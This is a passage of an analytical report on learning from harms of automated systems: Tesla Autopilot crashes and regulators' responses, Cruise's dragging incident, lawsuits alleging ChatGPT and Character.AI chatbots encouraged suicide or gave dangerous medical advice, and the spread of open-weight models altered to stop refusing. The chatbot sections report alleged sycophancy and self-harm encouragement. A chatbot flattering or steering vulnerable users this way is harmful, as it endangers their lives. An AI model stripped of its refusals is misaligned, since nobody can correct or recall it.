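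The authorities changed less. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make safety assessments mandatory for companies testing automated cars, and to evaluate the assessments. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an overview covering events up to September 2024, still describes them as voluntary and unevaluated.

### Williston and Delray Beach: a known failure recurs

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a trailer as the truck pulling it turned across the car's path. The trailer tore off the car's roof, and the car's driver died.

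According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the road, and the system neither slowed the car nor gave a warning. The Tesla driver and the truck driver had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

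In its manual, Tesla told owners to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps. The software could detect the type of road, but it let drivers turn on Autopilot on other roads, including the highway where this driver died.

That September, Tesla updated its whole fleet. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after at most three minutes without hands on the wheel, when before it had sometimes taken five. A driver who ignored enough warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until restarting the car. But drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

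NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) records that the regulator closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. None of the carmakers it contacted had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016, and a Mercedes it tested did no better than the Tesla. The whole industry shared this weakness, which may explain why NHTSA did not treat it as a defect in Tesla's cars.

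In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot outside the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with their plans. In a letter reported in Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that Tesla never officially responded.

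On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 mph, hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) reports that neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. As before, the trailer tore off the car's roof and the driver died.

The findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, on the Delray Beach crash, are almost the same as for Williston. In both crashes the truck driver failed to give way, the Tesla driver relied too much on automation, and Autopilot's design let that driver stop paying attention. For Delray Beach, the NTSB also listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that carmakers set such limits.

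Two crashes cannot show how many others the 2016 update prevented. Still, the safeguard the NTSB had requested almost 18 months before the second crash would probably have stopped Autopilot from operating on that road. The NTSB had published what it learned from the Williston crash, but it had no power to make Tesla or NHTSA act on it.

### The 2023 recall: a partial fix

NHTSA's later investigation of Autopilot was much larger. Its closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported by the end of August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were too thin or the other vehicle was at fault. Of the remaining 467:

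- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where tyres had little grip, such as on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off automatic steering by accident.

Fourteen people died in 13 of the crashes. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with the system and sent them a software update meant to make Autopilot's warnings more effective.

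NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. This high completion rate is a great advantage of software over mechanical parts, but the figure counts installed updates, which may prevent few crashes.

On the day it closed the investigation, in April 2024, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, with the camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

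The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence that the fix is partial. NHTSA listed no injuries from them, and it did not say how far the updated cars had driven, so the crash rate could have fallen. The test result and the optional settings are better evidence.

### Tesla's cases in 2026

NHTSA has since accepted some of Tesla's other repairs. It closed a probe into Tesla's remote driving feature after updates improved how cars detected obstacles and blocked cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). No incident had involved a major crash, and NHTSA judged the incidents too infrequent and minor to warrant further action. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that NHTSA also closed that inquiry in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

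NHTSA has a more serious investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires a supervising driver. In March the agency moved the investigation to the stage that typically precedes a recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says the agency is examining whether the system fails to detect poor visibility. NHTSA has reports of nine related incidents, one of them fatal.

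Courts have begun to award damages for such deaths. In 2019 a driver on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, more than six years after the death, jurors held Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and includes the Chamber's July brief supporting Tesla. If the verdict stands, carmakers will have a strong reason to prevent foreseeable misuse.

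In most of these crashes, a human driver was supposed to be the last safeguard. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the regulator NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### Cruise: withdrawal as a fix

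On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

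Withdrawing the cars is the surest way to prevent another dragging, and Cruise could do so because it ran the whole fleet itself. Its false report shows the risk of relying on companies to disclose what their products have done.

### Lives saved and crash rates

Recorded data can clear an automated system as well as implicate it. In 2026 a Tesla drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. Without that record, people might well have blamed the software. But the NTSB's overview notes that no rule requires cars to record how their automated systems operate, and after the Williston crash its investigators needed Tesla's own software to read the data.

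Investigators examine only crashes that happen, so their reports leave out the ones automated cars prevent, such as when a car brakes for a child whom a tired driver would have hit. Estimating how many lives these cars save requires comparing their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers under similar conditions.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the best comparison of this kind. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates up to January 2025 with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Crashes with serious injuries or worse were also significantly rarer, though there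 were too few to measure the difference precisely.

The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, but the study passed peer review and used crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on those streets. It is not evidence that Autopilot is safe, because Autopilot is a different system that shares the driving with a person.

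Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US average they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with the same death rate would have a better than even chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

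## Court filings and company data on chatbot deaths

No US agency investigates deaths that follow conversations with chatbots the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from *complaints*, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their allegations. Complaints often include passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers have picked from thousands of messages. The company can dispute all of it, and no jury weighs the evidence unless the case reaches trial. When judges decide whether a case can go ahead, they generally assume the allegations are true and ask only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a decision to let the case proceed is not a finding that the allegations are true.

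A chat transcript records exactly what the chatbot said but contains much less information about the user, whose illness or troubles at home may hardly appear in it.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on a character that behaved like a romantic partner, and that the company failed to protect a child who spoke of suicide. Garcia (2025) testified to a US Senate committee that chatbot memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

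Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Courthouse News reported. The judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce, according to Middle Tennessee State University. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google for its alleged part in developing the technology. The companies settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

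Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025) reports that the parents' lawyers said they would prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market.

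OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that his parents had quoted "selective portions of his chats". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them secret.

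The parents allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Their numbers and OpenAI's could both be correct, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next. Neither side's count shows what effect the conversations had on him. But if the allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger months before the company heard from a lawyer.

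### Later claims

On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes their claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

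Some later suits were brought by users who survived. A Californian with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Other suits concern the deaths of people other than the user. Relatives allege that ChatGPT played a part when a man killed his mother and then himself, and in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause their suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the overlap with state cases was too small to justify a halt. A woman has also sued over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

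Other lawsuits concern medical advice. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

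The epilepsy case is more like a crash investigation than the suicide cases are. A court would need to know what ChatGPT advised, whether the woman followed the advice, and whether the change in her medicine caused her death. Doctors can say a good deal about the cause of death. In a suicide case, the court has to decide how much a chatbot's words influenced a person who may already have been in danger.

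### The San Francisco proceeding and the states

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the suits share. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side; the plaintiffs are also suing Microsoft (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several of the plaintiffs are survivors, so the number of suits is not a count of deaths.

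The families' cases depend heavily on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Strict liability can apply to a product, but if ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service and predicts that the other claims will depend on causation.

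In the Raine case, OpenAI also pleaded "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to LexisNexis, which quotes the filing. According to a technology news report on the same filing, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. The misuse defence seems weak against the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen such use, because the company trains its models to respond to suicidal users.

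On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight new complaints, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

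The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make the company change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A state that sues a company for misleading consumers generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, the hardest issue in the families' cases. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and listed its protections for young users, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

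### Why counting deaths cannot settle the question

Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect at all on anyone's risk of suicide. A great many of its users would still die by suicide, simply because it has so many users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts them at more than 900 million a week. The World Health Organization's estimates imply a global suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. If users die at that rate, the expected number is

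900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

or more than 1,500 a week. Some of those people would have told ChatGPT how they felt. If one in ten did, about 8,000 families a year could find such a conversation after a death, even though by assumption the chatbot made no difference.

If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, the yearly total would be about 85,000 deaths, compared with about 77,000 if it lowered their risk by 5%. The difference is about 8,000 deaths, but raising the assumed background rate from 9 to 10 per 100,000 adds 9,000. Nobody knows the background rate for ChatGPT's users that precisely, because they differ from the world's population in age, country and health. Even a perfect count of deaths among users would therefore not show whether chatbots raise or lower the risk.

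A net reduction in deaths cannot clear a company in an individual case. A chatbot could talk 5,000 people out of suicide in a year and push 1,000 others towards it, so that fewer people died overall but 1,000 families lost someone who might otherwise have lived. Transcripts provide evidence about individual cases, but measuring the total effect requires a comparison group.

### Studies that could measure the effect

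The most obvious comparison is between chatbot use among people who died by suicide and use among similar people who did not. But distress may lead people to use chatbots, so heavier use among those who died would not show that the use did harm.

A randomised rollout avoids this problem. When OpenAI introduces a new safeguard, it could give it to some users a few months before others, in random order, and let independent researchers compare what happens to the two groups. Nobody would permanently miss out on the safeguard. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

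n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the safeguard. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance. To detect a 10% fall from 9 deaths per 100,000, each group would need about 17 million people for a full year. Few medical trials could dream of that, but it is under 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

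The study could be far smaller if it covered only people whose messages show signs of suicidal planning. Nobody has published the death rate for this group, but if, for illustration, 1% would otherwise die within a year, the study would need about 150,000 people per group. Measuring non-fatal outcomes, such as emergency visits for self-harm, would reduce that number further because they are more common than deaths.

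The practical obstacle is privacy, because researchers would have to link chat accounts to medical or death records. They would need consent or legal authority, and they would have to protect extremely sensitive data. The experiment would also measure only the effect of the safeguard, not of having chatbots at all.

Researchers could study whether chatbots increase self-harm by looking at sudden changes in access. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, but adults kept them. If self-harm then fell among 17-year-olds relative to 18-year-olds, and the two groups had followed similar trends before, that would be fairly good evidence that the chats had been harmful. This would work only if enough 17-year-olds had used the service for a change to show up in hospital data, and if they did not move to another chatbot.

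### What prompted the fixes

The companies have changed their products repeatedly since the first lawsuit, and California has changed the law.

| Date | Change | Events before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline | Garcia's suit, the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for users under 18 | Suit by families in Texas, the same week |
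| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Raine suit in August; Senate hearing on 16 September |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | Raine suit; work already under way when GPT-5 came out in August |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law, in force from January 2026 | Publicity about the Setzer and Raine cases |
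| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | Further suits, news reports and questions from regulators |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, to apply teenage settings | Plan announced in September 2025, on the day of the Senate hearing |
| February 2026 | OpenAI says it will soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it can notify if they may need support | Court order coordinating the California suits |
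| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit in June |

California's law requires companion chatbot companies to have and publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue. A company's managers cannot drop these duties at will, as they can the company's own settings.

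The companies announced safety changes much closer to the lawsuits than to the deaths. Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Setzer's mother sued, eight months after he died. Raine's parents sued more than four months after his death. That same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. A week later, the company set out a 120-day plan that included routing some conversations with people in acute distress to more careful models (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

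We can't tell from timing alone whether lawsuits or publicity led companies to make changes, because the two arrived together. A company may also learn of a death only when the family sues. When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, which is some evidence of its motives.

The Raine suit does not seem to have been the only cause of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks in early August 2025, before the suit. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was also already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that month. The suit probably sped up existing work and made the company say more about it.

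This record fits poorly with the theory of learning by doing. People's use of ChatGPT had produced the information, and OpenAI held it on its own computers, but the clearest responses came after grieving parents had found the conversations, hired lawyers and gone public. OpenAI would have learned nothing from a death if the family had never looked at the phone.

### Whether the fixes work

OpenAI published its first detailed figures in October 2025. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

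The company also compared responses before and after the 3 October update. More than 170 clinicians had helped with this work, some by writing model answers and others by rating responses. A good response to a suicidal user includes a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.

| Type of conversation | Users showing signs each week | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Acceptable responses on hard automated tests, before and after |
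|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

All three measures moved in the same direction, so the responses probably did improve. On the hard tests about suicide, failures fell from 23% to 9%. OpenAI chose those conversations because the model was likely to fail on them, so an ordinary user would see far fewer failures. The clinicians' ratings depend least on OpenAI's software, but the clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77% of responses.

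OpenAI does not give the actual rate of bad responses in real use. A fall of 65% could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of those 1.35 million people received one response that mattered, there would still be about 47,000 bad responses a week in the first case and about 4,700 in the second. All the measures are of ChatGPT's responses, judged by OpenAI's own guidelines, and none covers what happened to the user.

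There are fewer independent tests. On the day of the Raine suit, RAND researchers published a study of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which found that all three needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide, according to Fortune (2025). The study came out five weeks before OpenAI's update, so it is only a baseline. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and a Stanford laboratory tested several chatbots as teenagers might use them. They found that the chatbots handled explicit mentions of suicide better but still missed warning signs scattered through long conversations.

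OpenAI says it had already improved how ChatGPT handles long conversations, with over 95% reliability on a set of difficult ones. In 2026 the company added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI still calls this "a difficult, long-term challenge".

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after the October update. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that conversations with ChatGPT had made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that the chatbot raised the subject unprompted. They also allege that after he began to express suicidal thoughts, it did not end the conversation or alert anyone.

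No court has tested these claims, and one death cannot show that the update failed to reduce the danger overall. But if the family is right, ChatGPT failed a teenager over several weeks of conversation, the kind of failure OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was fixing.

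## Counts of model copies after release

OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it can undo a bad update. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have taken back. Its files get more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.

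Downloaded weights run without the developer's involvement, so the developer can't switch them off or repair them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, closing the official download page can still slow the spread, and a developer can also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion

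The best-known early case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and copies spread through file-sharing networks while Meta was asking websites to remove them. Hobbyists soon ran the model on home computers. In July Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone.

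*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI released one of them, DALL-E 2, in April as a hosted service. The company filtered sexual content out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got around some of these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

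That August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The release included a filter for sexual images, which anyone running the model on their own computer could turn off, and a licence that the company had no practical way to enforce. Within months, people had formed communities to make sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, without their consent.

Stable Diffusion was also trained on LAION-5B, a vast collection of images from the web. In December 2023 a researcher reported that the collection contained child sexual abuse material, and its publisher released a cleaned version in August 2024. This did not change the models already trained on the original, and people still use some of them.

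### Altered language models

Some people alter open-weight language models so that the models stop refusing dangerous requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a September report from the company 10a Labs, reports a search of Hugging Face for altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed to run more easily on ordinary computers.

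Each original model had 2.4 copies on average. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals and at least 1,011 had published copies, but only 24% of the accounts that had published originals had also published copies. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies under other accounts stay up.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that account the average falls to about 1.9. The average is also one total divided by another, so it doesn't show how many originals have no copies. Deleting an original with no copies might well remove it from public view.

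Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so Hugging Face could make many altered models harder to find by closing very few accounts. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after the researchers collected their data. They write that its models persist elsewhere, but they report no recount, which would have been the most direct test.

The researchers searched only one site and relied largely on keywords, so they missed private copies and models whose names didn't show that they had been altered. They counted *repositories*, the folders that hold a model's files, and several repositories can contain the same weights. They also used an AI model to sort the results and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. The total of 3,471 is therefore rough. The trend is probably more reliable. After a new tool automated most of the work in November 2025, the number of new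 originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Even if a site deleted every altered model it found, it would have to keep deleting replacements.

### Models that imitate real people

Civitai is a site where users share image models and *add-ons*, which are small files that adapt an image model to a particular style, object or person. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected the records of 221,304 add-ons in January 2025 and found that 33,804, about 15%, imitated real people. They relied on Civitai's own label for such files, so their count omits any that the site failed to label.

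In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used a different label, "Celebrity", which uploaders choose themselves, and found a similar total of 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads. In a separate set of about 2,000 models of real people, which the researchers identified by hand, 96% imitated women. Not every such model is for making sexual images. Civitai forbade users to post sexual images of real people on its site, but it had no control over what they did with the files after downloading them.

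In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Users organised to save them, and about 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic, and Kamachee et al., both take this figure from the news site 404 Media. Hugging Face's rules forbid nonconsensual sexual content, but some models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

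Those 5,000 are about 15% of the add-ons that Wagner and Cetinic had counted in January. People may have kept the rest privately or posted them on other sites, but the ban probably made most of them harder to find. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to people who make sexual images without consent.

Many banned models remained available on a less visible site. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied an anonymous forum where users request and post sexual images of real people. Over 41 days from late January to early March 2026, they collected working links to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, which keeps models that other sites have removed. About 900 of the models there (63.0%) had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them.

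The 63.0% figure is not a survival rate, because Cui and colleagues collected only working links, so a model that had vanished everywhere could not enter their sample. The archive would have preserved about 90% of the removed models if other sites had removed 1,000, and about 9% if they had removed 10,000, but the study would have found 63.0% in both cases. The study does establish that hundreds of models remained available after their first hosts removed them, and that people who wanted to abuse them knew where to look.

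### The Grok images

A hosted model can also leave behind copies of its outputs that nobody can recall. In late December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many users told it to undress people, mainly women and girls. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

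Kamachee and colleagues cite a different analysis, which put the peak at 7,751 images an hour. This conflicts with the figure of 3 million images in 11 days, which averages more than 11,000 an hour. The analysts probably used different samples or definitions. Even at the lower rate, Grok would have taken just over three hours to match the 24,105 sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues found in 41 days on the forum they studied. The forum's images were more explicit on the whole, and it is only one of many such places. Still, a hosted model with a huge audience can cause a lot of harm before its provider intervenes.

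Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk's companies took weeks to get the situation under control. The first limits were partial, and NBC News reported in a headline at the time that Grok would still make the images. But the companies could restrict every user at once, which no developer can do with published weights.

They could not retrieve pictures that users had already saved and shared. Harrison Dupré describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, in which abusers allegedly made sexual images of one of the teenagers from yearbook and homecoming photographs, then spread the images online. The estimates above cover the images Grok made, not the number still in circulation.

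On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies. They argue that the companies avoided safeguards when designing and launching the image feature, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) also reports an allegation that the companies built one mode to produce nudity. If the states are right, the failure could have been found before people used the feature.

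### Filtering the training data

Developers who plan to publish weights have to take most of their precautions before release. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found in joint research that filtering can be over 10 times more effective at resisting harmful retraining than defences added after training.

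Casper and colleagues report that, in independent tests, the best of the later defences lasted only a few hundred steps of retraining. Models trained on filtered data have lasted for thousands of steps, but even a tenfold improvement may still be a low barrier, because an attacker may be able to run that many steps in minutes for tens of dollars. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents.

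Filtering seems to work well for a whole field of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, and it was ineffective. A model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject may also answer questions about it if a user supplies a textbook.

Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, and users complained. This created something close to a natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that other people had built on each version. The last column is calculated from the ratio of sexual to other models, which they also give.

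| Version | First release | Sexual content filtered out? | Sexual models built on it | Other models built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | No | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Yes | 186 | About 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Not reported | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Hardly anybody built models on version 2. The number of sexual models fell by more than 99% between the first two versions, but the number of other models also fell by almost 99%. Some users wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images, although changes in its design may also have discouraged them.

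Users could abandon the filtered version because they still had version 1. A safer replacement makes an open model obsolete only if people prefer the replacement, and here most did not. The same filter might have prevented much more abuse in August 2022, when users had no unfiltered version to go back to.

### Staged access

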